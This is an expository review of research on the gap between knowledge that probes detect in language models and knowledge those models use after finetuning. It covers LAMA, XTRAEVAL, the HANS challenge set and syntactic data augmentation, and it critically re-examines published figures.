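# Knowledge that language models hold but do not use: the gap between probing and finetuning

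## How a model's knowledge is probed and how it is put to use

A language model is a neural network that predicts words from the words around them. Training on large amounts of text adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The trained model can then supply facts and follow rules of grammar without consulting a document, and researchers call this its parametric knowledge. This knowledge may show up in one test but not in another. For example, a model may complete a sentence with the right fact, or its internal states may distinguish the doer of an action from its target. Yet the same model may fail a task that requires that fact or distinction, even after further training on the task.

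If a model has stored facts about two similar things and then learns a task on examples about one of them, developers commonly expect it to perform the task on the other as well. Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, point out that instruction tuning rests on this expectation, because developers train a model to follow instructions on a limited set of tasks and count on it to use the rest of its knowledge for new tasks.

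### Pretraining, hidden states and finetuning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict words. Google pretrained BERT, a model used in many of the early studies of the problem, on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The text was split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network had to predict a random 15% of them, most of which were replaced with a blank. For each one, the network assigned a probability to every token in a vocabulary of 30,000, and training adjusted the weights to make the original token more probable. The network also learned to judge whether two sentences were adjacent in the source. GPT models instead predict each token from the tokens before it. Neither method needs people to label facts or parts of speech.

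A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to make a prediction. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called its hidden state, from the vectors in the layer below. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers and 110 million weights; the larger has 24 layers, hidden states of 1,024 numbers and 340 million weights. Because a hidden state depends on the surrounding tokens, the vector for "man" differs between "The man saw the elephant" and "The man was seen by the elephant", and the difference may carry information about who saw whom. An output layer then turns the last layer's hidden states into word probabilities.

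Finetuning continues the training on labelled examples of a particular task, the downstream task. For classification, Devlin and colleagues replaced the output layer that predicts words with a new one, often called a head. The head reads a single vector *C*, the final hidden state of a marker placed at the start of every input. With *K* possible labels and hidden states of length *H*, the head is a *K* × *H* table of weights *W*, and the label probabilities are softmax(*CW*ᵀ), where softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A true-or-false task on the smaller BERT therefore adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights to the 110 million old ones, and finetuning changes them all. Finetuning takes little compute compared with pretraining. For a standard collection of language tasks, Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times, and each of their results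 can be reproduced from the pretrained model within an hour on Google's specialised hardware.

A model finetuned in this way no longer answers through the layer that learned to produce words. Whatever information about Paris and France helped it fill a blank with "Paris" now has to reach the marker's vector and push it towards "true" or "false". Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before finetuning. With instruction tuning, by contrast, the model still answers in words.

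### Prompt probes and classifier probes

The literature uses "probe" for two different procedures. In a prompt probe, an unchanged model completes a sentence or answers a question. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built the best-known one, LAMA. They stored each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (Dante, born in, Florence), wrote a template for most relations by hand, and had the model fill the blank in "Dante was born in ___" by ranking about 21,000 candidate tokens. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing object correctly. The largest part of LAMA covers 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database, with up to 1,000 facts for each.

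This kind of test involves no training, but its results depend on wording. Petroni and colleagues found that changing the template raised or lowered the number of right answers for some relations, so they treat a score from hand-written templates as a lower bound on what the model knows. One remedy is to tune the prompt. Kazemnejad and colleagues placed three trainable vectors before the subject and three after it, with a separate set for each relation, and trained only those vectors while keeping the model's weights fixed. This takes additional facts, both for training and for choosing the best version. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, a 2021 review, notes that tuning often requires a large validation set, which may be hard to obtain in practice.

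To build a classifier probe, researchers run labelled sentences through a model, record the hidden states at some layer, and train a separate classifier to predict the label from the hidden state alone (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). The label might be a word's part of speech, or whether a noun names the doer of the action. The model's weights stay frozen. If the classifier does well on new sentences, researchers conclude that the hidden states encode the property. The procedure requires access to the model's internals, labelled examples for every property of interest, and a choice of layer and classifier. Belinkov traces it to two studies from 2015, in which researchers predicted grammatical and semantic properties from fixed word vectors. Within a few years, others had applied it to sentence vectors and translation systems.

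In a prompt probe the model produces the answer, whereas in a classifier probe a second network produces it without using the model's output. A classifier probe is closer to finetuning than to prompting. For example, a linear probe on the final hidden state of BERT's [CLS] token has the same form as the finetuning head, but finetuning also changes BERT's own weights. A classifier probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe reads, which Belinkov counts as a main limitation of the method.

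| Procedure | What training changes | Data required | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt probe, hand-written | Nothing | The facts to test and a template for each relation | The model's word prediction |
| Prompt probe, tuned | A few vectors around the subject | The same facts, plus others for training and validation | The model's word prediction |
| Classifier probe | A separate classifier | Examples labelled for the property | The separate classifier |
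| Finetuning with a new head | The head and all the model's weights | Examples labelled for the task | The new head |

### The utilization gap

For facts, the distance between probing and finetuning can have an exact measure. Take a set of *N* facts and let *a* be the share that the model gives correctly under a prompt probe. This is its identifiable knowledge. Now build a downstream task out of those *aN* facts only, finetune the model on some of them, and let *u* be its accuracy on the others. Its usable knowledge is *a* × *u*, and the utilization gap is what remains of the identifiable share:

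*a* − *a* × *u* = *a* × (1 − *u*)

The formula comes from Kazemnejad and colleagues, who call their procedure "extract, train, and evaluate". The gap excludes the facts that the model never supplied, a share of 1 − *a*, so a model is not penalized for failing to apply facts it did not have.

In an invented example, researchers collect 1,000 facts about the capitals of countries, states and provinces. The unchanged model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and it gets 600 of the 1,000 facts right, so *a* = 0.6. The researchers set the other 400 aside. For each of the 600, they write one true statement and one false one, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney". They finetune the model as a true-or-false classifier on the statements from 360 facts and test it on the remaining 240. They count a fact as applied only if the classifier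 labels both of its statements correctly, which it does for 180 facts, so *u* = 180/240 = 0.75. Australia is among the 60 failures because the classifier labels both of its statements true.

Usable knowledge is then 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the utilization gap is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. Of the 1,000 facts, 400 are missing, about 450 are usable, and about 150 are ones the model can state but the classifier gets wrong. The last two figures are estimates because they extend a result on 240 facts to all 600, which is justified if the split is random.

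Lucky guesses can raise *u*. A classifier that tossed a coin for every statement would label both statements correctly for a quarter of the facts, and its usable knowledge under the formula would be 0.15. Scores from tasks with different odds of a lucky answer are therefore not directly comparable. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept those odds low by having the model pick the one right document out of several hundred. The gap also grows with *a* when *u* stays the same. A model with *a* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8 has a gap of 0.18, while one with *a* = 0.3 and *u* = 0.5 has a gap of 0.15, although the first applies a larger share of what it knows. Comparing how well models use their knowledge therefore calls for looking at *u* by itself as well as the gap.

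For grammar, researchers compare a classifier probe's accuracy with the finetuned model's accuracy on specially written sentences, since there is no such list of *N* items that a model either outputs or doesn't. The two accuracies come from different tests, so subtracting one from the other would mean little.

### How the puzzle arose

The conflict between probing and finetuning results became apparent around 2019, in studies of grammar. Classifier probes were finding a great deal of linguistic structure in BERT. In one study, a probe recovered semantic roles (who did what to whom in a sentence) from BERT's hidden states with over 90% accuracy. The same year, another group finetuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the model relied largely on whether the two shared words. They showed this with a challenge set, a collection of test examples on which that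 shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Further experiments tested which rule a model learns when its finetuning data fit more than one. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), researchers finetuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on sentences whose labels fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. They concluded that pretraining can teach a model to prefer the grammatical rule, but only with a lot of pretraining data.

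In a talk titled *You can lead a horse to water*, Pavlick (2020) called the findings from probes and from challenge sets "seemingly contradictory". Pavlick doubted that forgetting during finetuning caused the apparent contradiction or that a lack of training data fully explained it, and put more weight on how accessible a feature is after pretraining. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked more specifically why a model would rely on an unreliable feature when its hidden states also offer a reliable one and the training data support both. Pavlick's (2021) review, *Semantic Structure in Deep Learning*, divides a model's work into turning text into representations and turning representations into behaviour. On that account, the probing results suggest that the first part works comparatively well, and the failures on challenge sets suggest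 that the problem lies in the second.

The models in those studies were small by present standards, and later work has found that related gaps shrink as models grow. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares the grammatical knowledge reflected in a model's probabilities with the knowledge it can state when asked. In the best-resourced languages, the difference in accuracy for Google's Gemma 3 base models falls from 0.473 at 1 billion parameters to 0.070 at 27 billion. The experiments in *LUMOS* (2026) suggest a similar trend for facts. On material from the training data, linear probes ranked ahead of the models' answers at 7 and 13 billion parameters, but at 32 billion the answers ranked ahead in at least one condition. Neither comparison measures the utilization gap, which would require finetuning a model for a downstream task and testing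 it on that task.

### Five candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed five reasons why finetuned models do not use some of the knowledge that probing detects, and more than one may apply to the same model.

- The probe is inflated: a model may guess the answer to a prompt from surface cues, and a classifier probe may memorise its own training labels, so that the score overstates what the model knows.
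- The finetuning data do not call for the knowledge, either because a cruder rule fits nearly all the examples or because, as in the theory of *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025), they cover too few of the patterns through which pretraining stored the facts.
- A shortcut is easier to extract, meaning that a classifier can learn it from the pretrained model with less data and effort than the property that really determines the label.
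- The knowledge sits out of reach of the task's computation, a possibility raised by *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), where facts that a model acquired in one task format often failed to emerge in another.
- Finetuning does damage, by overwriting the knowledge or by breaking the path through which the pretrained model reached it.

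## Tests built from facts the model can already state

To measure the utilization gap, Kazemnejad and colleagues finetuned each model on a task built only from facts it had already stated correctly. They wanted a task that lacked the shortcuts of ordinary finetuning data and in which every training example required the knowledge being tested. In their preprint, they called the procedure XTEVAL and tested larger models from only one family. In the published version, they renamed it XTRAEVAL and added a second family.

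### From a stated fact to a retrieval task

The facts come from LAMA, which supplies 34,039 triples of subject, relation and object. Kazemnejad and colleagues illustrate their method with the triple (Barack Obama, graduated from, Harvard). LAMA has no relation for where a person studied, but each step works on this example as it would on a real item.

The first step is to find out whether the model can state the fact. Obama's name goes between the vectors tuned for the relation, and the model passes if it ranks "Harvard" first among all tokens. These vectors form a soft prompt, and Kazemnejad and colleagues took the method from *Learning How to Ask* (Qin and Eisner, 2021). The vectors need not match any word. Qin and Eisner give the template "___ performed until his death in ___", which suits the singer Cab Calloway but not the painter Mary Cassatt. Tuning the vectors for "performed" and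 "his" can make the template less specific to an occupation and a gender. On the Wikidata part of LAMA, tuning raised the accuracy of the smaller BERT from 31% with hand-written templates to between 48% and 51%.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tuned their soft prompts on 29,029 additional facts, or about 700 per relation, and used another 7,255 to choose the best versions.

If the model answers "Harvard", the fact moves on to the second step. Removing the object gives a query, "Where did Obama graduate from?" A generator then fills randomly chosen templates to write one-sentence documents. The right one might be "Barack Obama graduated from Harvard." For training, the generator also writes twelve wrong documents, four of each of these kinds:

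- another object, as in "Barack Obama earned a degree from Stanford";
- another subject, as in "Bill Gates received his degree from Harvard";
- another relation, as in "Barack Obama was born in Harvard".

It writes new ones for every pass through the data, so the model cannot simply memorise them. A random 60% of the identified facts are used for training and the other 40% for testing. For BERT, this gives about 9,600 training facts and 6,400 test facts out of about 16,100.

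In the third step the model becomes a scorer. It reads the query and one document together, and a new head with random starting weights turns a single hidden state into a number, the score *s*(*q*, *d*). In BERT and RoBERTa, the head reads the hidden state of the marker that opens the input. GPT-Neo and OPT process text from left to right, so there it reads the last token's. Finetuning changes both the head and the model to reduce a loss called InfoNCE:

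*L* = −log [ exp *s*(*q*, *d*⁺) / Σ exp *s*(*q*, *d*) ]

Here *d*⁺ is the right document, and the sum runs over all thirteen. The fraction is the probability the scorer assigns to the right document. If all thirteen get the same score, that probability is 1/13 and the loss is about 2.56. If the Harvard sentence scores 3 and the others 0, the probability rises to 0.63 and the loss falls to 0.47.

Suppose the Obama fact is in the test share. The finetuned model now has to find the Harvard sentence in a much larger collection. The collection also contains a sentence about Obama's studies for each of the other objects, 50 wrong sentences of each of six other kinds, and 50 sentences that are true but irrelevant to the query. One of the six kinds keeps only the object ("Steve Jobs died in Harvard"), and another keeps only the relation ("McGill is the alma mater of Justin Trudeau"). The model gets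 credit only if the Harvard sentence has the highest score.

### Results for four small models

Kazemnejad and colleagues first ran the procedure on four models of roughly 125 million parameters. They used three random seeds each for the soft prompts, the split and the finetuning, which made 27 runs per model.

| Model | Identifiable knowledge | Downstream accuracy | Usable knowledge | Utilization gap | Downstream accuracy on unseen relations |
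|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.106 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.079 | 0.36 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.068 | 0.13 |
| OPT | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.063 | 0.10 |

Each model failed to apply about a fifth of the facts it had just stated. BERT had the most identifiable knowledge but applied the smallest share of it. RoBERTa had more identifiable knowledge than GPT-Neo but almost the same amount of usable knowledge. Downstream accuracy varied little between runs, with standard deviations of about 0.01.

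For the last column, Kazemnejad and colleagues split the facts by relation instead of at random, finetuning the models on 60% of the relations and testing them on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply, and the order of the models nearly reversed. The models did poorly because they had not practiced the tested relations. Whether the people and places in a test fact had appeared in finetuning made little difference. BERT scored 0.245 on familiar entities and 0.236 on unfamiliar ones, and RoBERTa, which had the largest gap, scored 0.38 and 0.32.

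Kazemnejad and colleagues tested whether weak training could explain the ordinary gap of a fifth by changing the number of wrong documents per training query. With 6 wrong documents BERT reached 0.760, and with 30 it reached 0.797; OPT went from 0.797 to 0.827. They describe accuracy as unchanged, but it rose by three or four points in these two models. At that rate, more wrong documents would not close the gap. With 27 or 30 wrong documents, GPT-Neo's average fell to 0.76, and its standard deviation jumped from about 0.01 to 0.22. These figures would result if two of the 27 runs had scored zero and the other 25 about 0.82, so finetuning may occasionally have failed altogether.

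They also built the task from smaller samples of each model's known facts. OPT's accuracy barely changed once the sample reached two fifths of the facts, but BERT's rose steadily, from 0.54 with a fifth of them to 0.70 with two fifths and 0.78 with all, so BERT at least was still learning the task from additional examples. The check may understate the value of more data. The generator draws its wrong objects from the model's known facts, so if it drew them from the reduced sample here, a smaller sample also meant fewer alternatives to the right document and an easier test.

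### Larger models

Kazemnejad and colleagues repeated the procedure on OPT models of up to 13 billion parameters and on two LLaMA models. They concluded that larger models know more facts but are no better at applying them, which is the study's best-known claim. The last column below shows the gap, recalculated with their formula, which multiplies identifiable knowledge by the share of failures.

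| Model | Identifiable knowledge | Downstream accuracy | Usable knowledge | Gap as printed | Gap by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.368 | 0.684 | 0.251 | 0.094 | 0.116 |
| OPT-350M | 0.384 | 0.745 | 0.286 | 0.081 | 0.098 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.440 | 0.749 | 0.329 | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.476 | 0.746 | 0.355 | 0.103 | 0.121 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.509 | 0.382 | 0.194 | 0.271 | 0.315 |
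| OPT-13B | 0.541 | 0.716 | 0.387 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.695 | 0.755 | 0.528 | 0.138 | 0.170 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.701 | 0.751 | 0.529 | 0.150 | 0.175 |

The printed gaps are 14% to 19% too small. Subtracting usable from identifiable knowledge in the columns beside them also gives the recalculated values. The printed gaps for the four small models match the formula, so only the scaling results are affected, and their direction stays the same.

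The paper reports two conflicting sets of results for OPT-125M. In the comparison of small models, OPT-125M states 0.344 of the facts and reaches a downstream accuracy of 0.818. In the scaling experiment, which supposedly follows the same procedure, it states 0.368 of the facts and reaches an accuracy of 0.684. The standard deviation between runs is below 0.01 in both cases, so chance does not explain the 0.134 difference in accuracy. The paper gives no explanation. The discrepancy matters because OPT-125M is the starting point of the scaling trend. Larger OPT models apply a slightly greater share of what they know than OPT-125M does if its accuracy is 0.684, but a smaller share if it is 0.818.

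OPT-6.7B is another anomaly. Its accuracy fell to 0.38 every time Kazemnejad and colleagues repeated the experiment, and they suspect that something went wrong in its pretraining. Yet under the soft prompts it states 51% of the facts, as expected for its size. If the model has the facts and still scores poorly after finetuning, then downstream accuracy depends on something besides knowledge, such as how well a given model responds to this kind of training. This could also affect the other models' scores, less visibly. Kazemnejad and colleagues used one learning rate throughout. They had tried two higher rates in early experiments but report no lower one, and they doubled the batch size for OPT-6.7B and all larger models.

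Even with clean numbers, comparing model sizes would be difficult because the models are tested on different facts. LLaMA-7B is tested on facts from the 70% of LAMA that it can state, and OPT-125M on facts from the 37% that it can state. The larger model's additional facts are probably more obscure, and they bring in more objects, each of which adds a wrong document to the test. Both effects would lower its accuracy. Flat accuracy across sizes could therefore hide improvement on the facts that both models know. Testing both models on only those facts would reveal it.

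Kazemnejad and colleagues illustrate the effect of the gap by saying that OPT-125M can state 34% of the facts, but only OPT-13B, which is about a hundred times larger, can apply that many. Their table, however, shows that OPT-2.7B already applies 35.5%. The claim is true if OPT-125M's figure is instead taken from the scaling experiment, where it is 36.8%.

Models finetuned in this way, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters and excluding OPT-6.7B, picked the right document for 72% to 75% of their own facts, with no sign that size helped. The evidence for the largest models is thin, with two finetuning runs for OPT-13B and one for LLaMA-13B. Because identifiable knowledge grew with model size while accuracy stayed level, the gap between the knowledge models held and the knowledge they used widened.

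### Guessing in the first step

The calculation assumes that a model knows every fact it states. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested that assumption in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, using the same 34,039 facts. With OptiPrompt, their version of soft prompts, the smaller BERT got 48.6% of the facts right, close to the 47% in XTRAEVAL. They then tuned prompts for networks of the same design with random weights. These networks had not been pretrained on any text, so anything they got right had to come from the facts used to tune the prompt.

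On a slightly reduced test set, the random version of the smaller BERT still got 19.9% right, against 50.8% for the pretrained model. Random versions of the larger BERT and RoBERTa scored 19.3% and 19.6%. Random models can score this well because some answers are very common. In LAMA, the answer is "Antarctica" for 72% of the items about continents and "French" for 60% of those about native languages. These are also the most common answers in the facts used for tuning, and a few tuned vectors are enough to make a network give the most common answer every time. Some names also hint at the answer. A simple word-counting classifier reached 24.6% on LAMA without any language model, having learned that a body with "football" in its name is usually a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

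Zhong and colleagues called a fact easy if this classifier got it right, or if a BERT with some or all of its pretrained weights randomized did so after finetuning. By that standard, 10,546 facts were easy and 23,493 were hard. OptiPrompt's accuracy, averaged over relations, was 75.6% on the easy facts and 33.0% on the hard ones. Their results for each relation imply that about 9,100 of the 16,300 facts OptiPrompt got right, or 56%, were easy. BERT need not have guessed them all, since hand-written templates, which were not tuned on those training facts, still recovered 41.5% of the easy facts. But the score alone does not show which ones it guessed.

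Untuned prompts have this problem too. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a second set of facts with LAMA's relations in which each possible answer occurs equally often. The larger BERT's accuracy with hand-written templates dropped from 30.4% to 16.5%. The five answers it gave most often for a relation made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and still made up 52% on the balanced set, where the five most common correct answers covered only 8% of the facts. Some of the drop may be due to rarer answers, which a model is less likely to know. Cao and colleagues also found that hiding the subject barely changed the predictions for many relations. The best prompts were those that matched LAMA's distribution of answers, regardless of what the prompts meant. For the place where a person worked, "was born in" scored 40% and "used to work in" only 11%.

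In a related check, Qin and Eisner tested soft prompts on a split of the facts in which no test answer appeared in the training set. Tuning raised the smaller BERT's score from 18.9% to 23.0%, whereas the same kind of tuning had raised it from 34.1% to 50.7% on the ordinary split. Soft prompts draw out some knowledge that ordinary wording misses, but much of their advantage depends on having seen the answers.

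Other evidence suggests that prompts miss some of what models know. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested each fact with many different prompts and found that models hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) restricted the output to a list of entities and got substantially better answers from models of 135 million to 70 billion parameters. Missed facts lower the estimate of what a model knows, but they don't directly affect its downstream accuracy on the XTRAEVAL task, which includes guessed facts but not missed ones.

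Correct guesses can shrink or widen the measured gap. Suppose the soft prompt makes a model answer "Antarctica" for every place. The first step then keeps only the places that are in Antarctica, so every continent fact in the task has the same object. A scorer can learn to prefer sentences ending in "Antarctica" and get them all right without knowing anything about the places. Guessing inflates both identifiable and usable knowledge in this case, and the gap disappears. In another relation, the soft prompt may use a link between surnames and languages that the scorer does not learn. Those facts then count as known but unused, although the model never knew them.

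Kazemnejad and colleagues argue that only internal knowledge can solve their task, because overlapping words are equally common in right and wrong documents. This claim is too strong. A scorer can reject documents about Bill Gates or about Obama's birthplace by comparing them with the query. The remaining documents differ in the object, and the objects the scorer saw most often in training are a useful guide to the right one. The several hundred wrong documents make success unlikely only for a scorer that picks at random.

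### What the scorer must learn

A finetuned scorer could also fail on facts that the model knows, for reasons that have little to do with retrieving them. In the first step, the soft prompt stands in for the relation, so the model never has to read the words "graduated from", and it answers through the output layer it already has from pretraining. The scorer gets an ordinary question and a sentence from a random template. It has to recognise that "earned a degree from" and "is the alma mater of" express what the question asks, judge the sentence, and convert that judgement into a score through a randomly initialised head. It can fail at any of these tasks even if the model still links Obama to Harvard.

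The collapse on unseen relations fits this account. Each soft prompt was trained on about 700 facts for its own relation, whereas the scorer was trained on none for the relations in that test. This difference in training data may explain part of the gap between stating and applying such facts.

The marking may also be too strict. Obama also holds a degree from Columbia, so a sentence saying so would be true but count as wrong. When Petroni and colleagues ranked answers for LAMA, they first removed the other valid objects. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe no such filter for their documents, and they include a sentence for every other object. About 38% of LAMA's facts belong to relations that allow several right answers, such as which countries share a border or which languages a person speaks. These make up nearly a third of the facts that OptiPrompt got right. It is unknown how many of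 the scorers' errors were true sentences, but even a modest number would matter because the whole gap is a fifth of the facts.

Finally, finetuning may have damaged the models' knowledge. Kazemnejad and colleagues kept the learning rate low to prevent this, but they do not report retesting whether the finetuned models could state the facts.

A few additional experiments would distinguish these possibilities:

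- Finetune a network with random weights on the same task. Its accuracy would show how much a scorer can achieve from patterns in the training facts alone, and only the part above that level could reflect pretrained knowledge.
- Test the scorer on facts that the model could not state. If it does nearly as well on them, its accuracy says little about the use of known facts.
- Put the fact in front of the query, so that the model reads "Barack Obama graduated from Harvard" before it scores the documents. Errors that persist must come from reading, comparing or marking.
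- Let the unchanged model rank the same documents by how probable it finds each sentence. If it already fails there, finetuning is not to blame.
- Run the soft prompts again after finetuning, with the original output layer restored. A fact that the model can still state has survived, even if the scorer gets it wrong.

The facts could also be chosen by a stricter test. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) asks each question many times, each time after different randomly chosen examples, and treats a fact as highly known only if the model is always right. No prompt is tuned, so common answers can't be stored in trained vectors, although the model could still be biased towards them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one suitable context, but it knows the fact only if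 it answers correctly whatever the phrasing or direction of the question. Success with a single tuned prompt per relation shows at most that a fact is encoded, so some of what XTRAEVAL counts as known but unused would, on these definitions, be encoded but not known.

### Evidence from newer models

OPT and LLaMA date from 2022 and 2023, and there appears to be no published repeat of the full procedure on models from 2025 or 2026. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* is the nearest recent study. It followed 230 facts through the training of the 7- and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 models, which are open and have intermediate versions available. The researchers tested each fact at 105 points in the smaller model's training, using six formats that included completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from a list, and judging whether a statement is true. They predicted that once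 a model could retrieve a fact in one format, it would also retrieve it in any other format in which it was competent. The prediction failed for 48% of fact-format pairs in the 7-billion-parameter model and 50% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

When a fact first emerged in a format that requires the model to produce the answer, it carried over to true-or-false judgement in 76% to 94% of cases. Facts that first emerged in formats where the model only picks or judges an answer carried over less often, reaching formats other than true-or-false judgement in 3% to 42% of cases. XTRAEVAL tests the easier direction, from producing "Harvard" to judging a sentence about it, and its success rates of about 0.7 to 0.8 are not far from the first range. The measures differ too much for a close comparison, and the OLMo study trained no scorer. Still, the OLMo study suggests that a model can fail to use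 a noticeable share of its facts when the format changes, even without finetuning for a new task or training a new head.

The same study offers a reason. In four models from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families, the researchers searched for small sets of components that a model needs for one fact in one format. For facts about official languages, switching off such a set in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. If a model partly stores its facts by format, then stating a fact and scoring a sentence about it may use different components, and finetuning on other facts need not connect them. This supports the idea that a model can hold knowledge that its computation for a task cannot reach. The researchers caution that they did not count how many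 such sets hold a given fact, and that they tested only well-known facts the models could already handle in every format.

For facts that researchers had inserted by finetuning, *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) also found a gap between memorising and using them that larger models did not close. In XTRAEVAL, models that could recall a fact before finetuning often failed to recognise it afterwards. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found the reverse pattern in three models finetuned on MedMCQA, a collection of medical multiple-choice questions. They could still recognise facts from outside medicine but recalled them less reliably in open-ended answers.

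## Classifiers that ignore grammar their representations contain

Kazemnejad and colleagues designed their retrieval task to exclude shortcuts, but ordinary finetuning data contain many. The best-studied case is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis. MNLI, a standard training set, has 392,702 such pairs, each labeled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses.

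The smaller BERT, finetuned on MNLI, correctly classifies about 84% of new sentence pairs from the same source. It also tends to conclude that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer". Yet a probe had recovered semantic roles from BERT's hidden states with over 90% accuracy, and those roles would be enough to tell the two sentences apart.

### Word overlap as a shortcut

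McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI pick up three rules of thumb. Each rule in the table is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap.

| The premise entails ... | A pair for which the rule fails | MNLI pairs that fit | MNLI pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
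| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

In MNLI, a model that answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis would be right for 89% of those pairs. In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to label those pairs as contradictions and keep the overlap rule for everything else. That leaves 128 of nearly 400,000 training pairs as evidence against the rule.

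McCoy and colleagues built a challenge set called HANS to test whether models follow the rules. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. The vocabulary makes either version of a swapped sentence plausible, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it describes something unlikely. Where a template depends on a verb's grammar, the verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction.

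BERT and three models without pretraining labelled nearly all the entailed pairs correctly. On the non-entailed half, they mostly scored below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the others on the pairs testing word overlap. It got 39% right when the hypothesis turned two nouns joined by "and" into subject and object ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist" / "The actor saw the doctor"), but 0% when it swapped the subject and object. Crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves, scoring 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the rest, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

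McCoy and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to the training data. Earlier work had shown that BERT handles subject-verb agreement well, which requires telling a subject from an object. They thought it unlikely that finetuning on a much smaller corpus had substantially changed what BERT could represent, but they did not probe the finetuned model.

They also added 30,000 pairs with the same structures as HANS to the training data, after which BERT did very well on the challenge set. To check whether it had only memorised the templates, they repeated the experiment with some templates left out. BERT generalised to some of the missing constructions, such as sentences that open with "certainly" or "probably". But when the only passives added were ones that were not entailed, it got every entailed passive wrong.

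### Missed connection and representational inadequacy

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) compares two explanations that make different predictions. One, the representational inadequacy hypothesis, is that BERT's pretrained hidden states lack some of the grammar that the task requires. BERT would then need many examples to learn from scratch how each construction affects inference, and examples of one construction would hardly help with another.

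According to the missed connection hypothesis, BERT does extract the grammar, but MNLI has too few examples showing that it matters for inference. If so, a few examples of one construction should be enough to teach BERT to use the grammar, and the improvement should spread to other constructions. Min and colleagues point out that both hypotheses can be right, each for different parts of grammar.

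For their most successful test, they took transitive sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", which the premise does not entail. They did not check whether the new sentences were natural, and some labels were wrong. If the buyer met the seller, for instance, the seller probably also met the buyer.

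They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to 297,000 examples from MNLI and finetuned BERT 15 times on each mixture. The largest addition made up 0.4% of the training data, but it contained over four times as many counterexamples to the overlap rule as all of MNLI. The table shows accuracy on HANS with no added pairs and with 1,215.

| Type of overlap pair | Not entailed, before | Not entailed, after | Entailed, before | Entailed, after |
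|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0.19 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Prepositional phrases | 0.41 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Relative clauses | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Joined nouns | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Passives | 0.01 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| All overlap pairs | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 0.84. Most of the benefit came from the first few hundred pairs. With 405 pairs, accuracy on all non-entailed overlap pairs was already 0.71. Shuffled sentences with random labels did not help.

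The additions made BERT answer "not entailed" more often, which lowered its accuracy on entailed pairs. This shift explains only part of the improvement. For relative clauses, the average of the entailed and non-entailed scores rose from 0.66 to 0.86, where a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.50.

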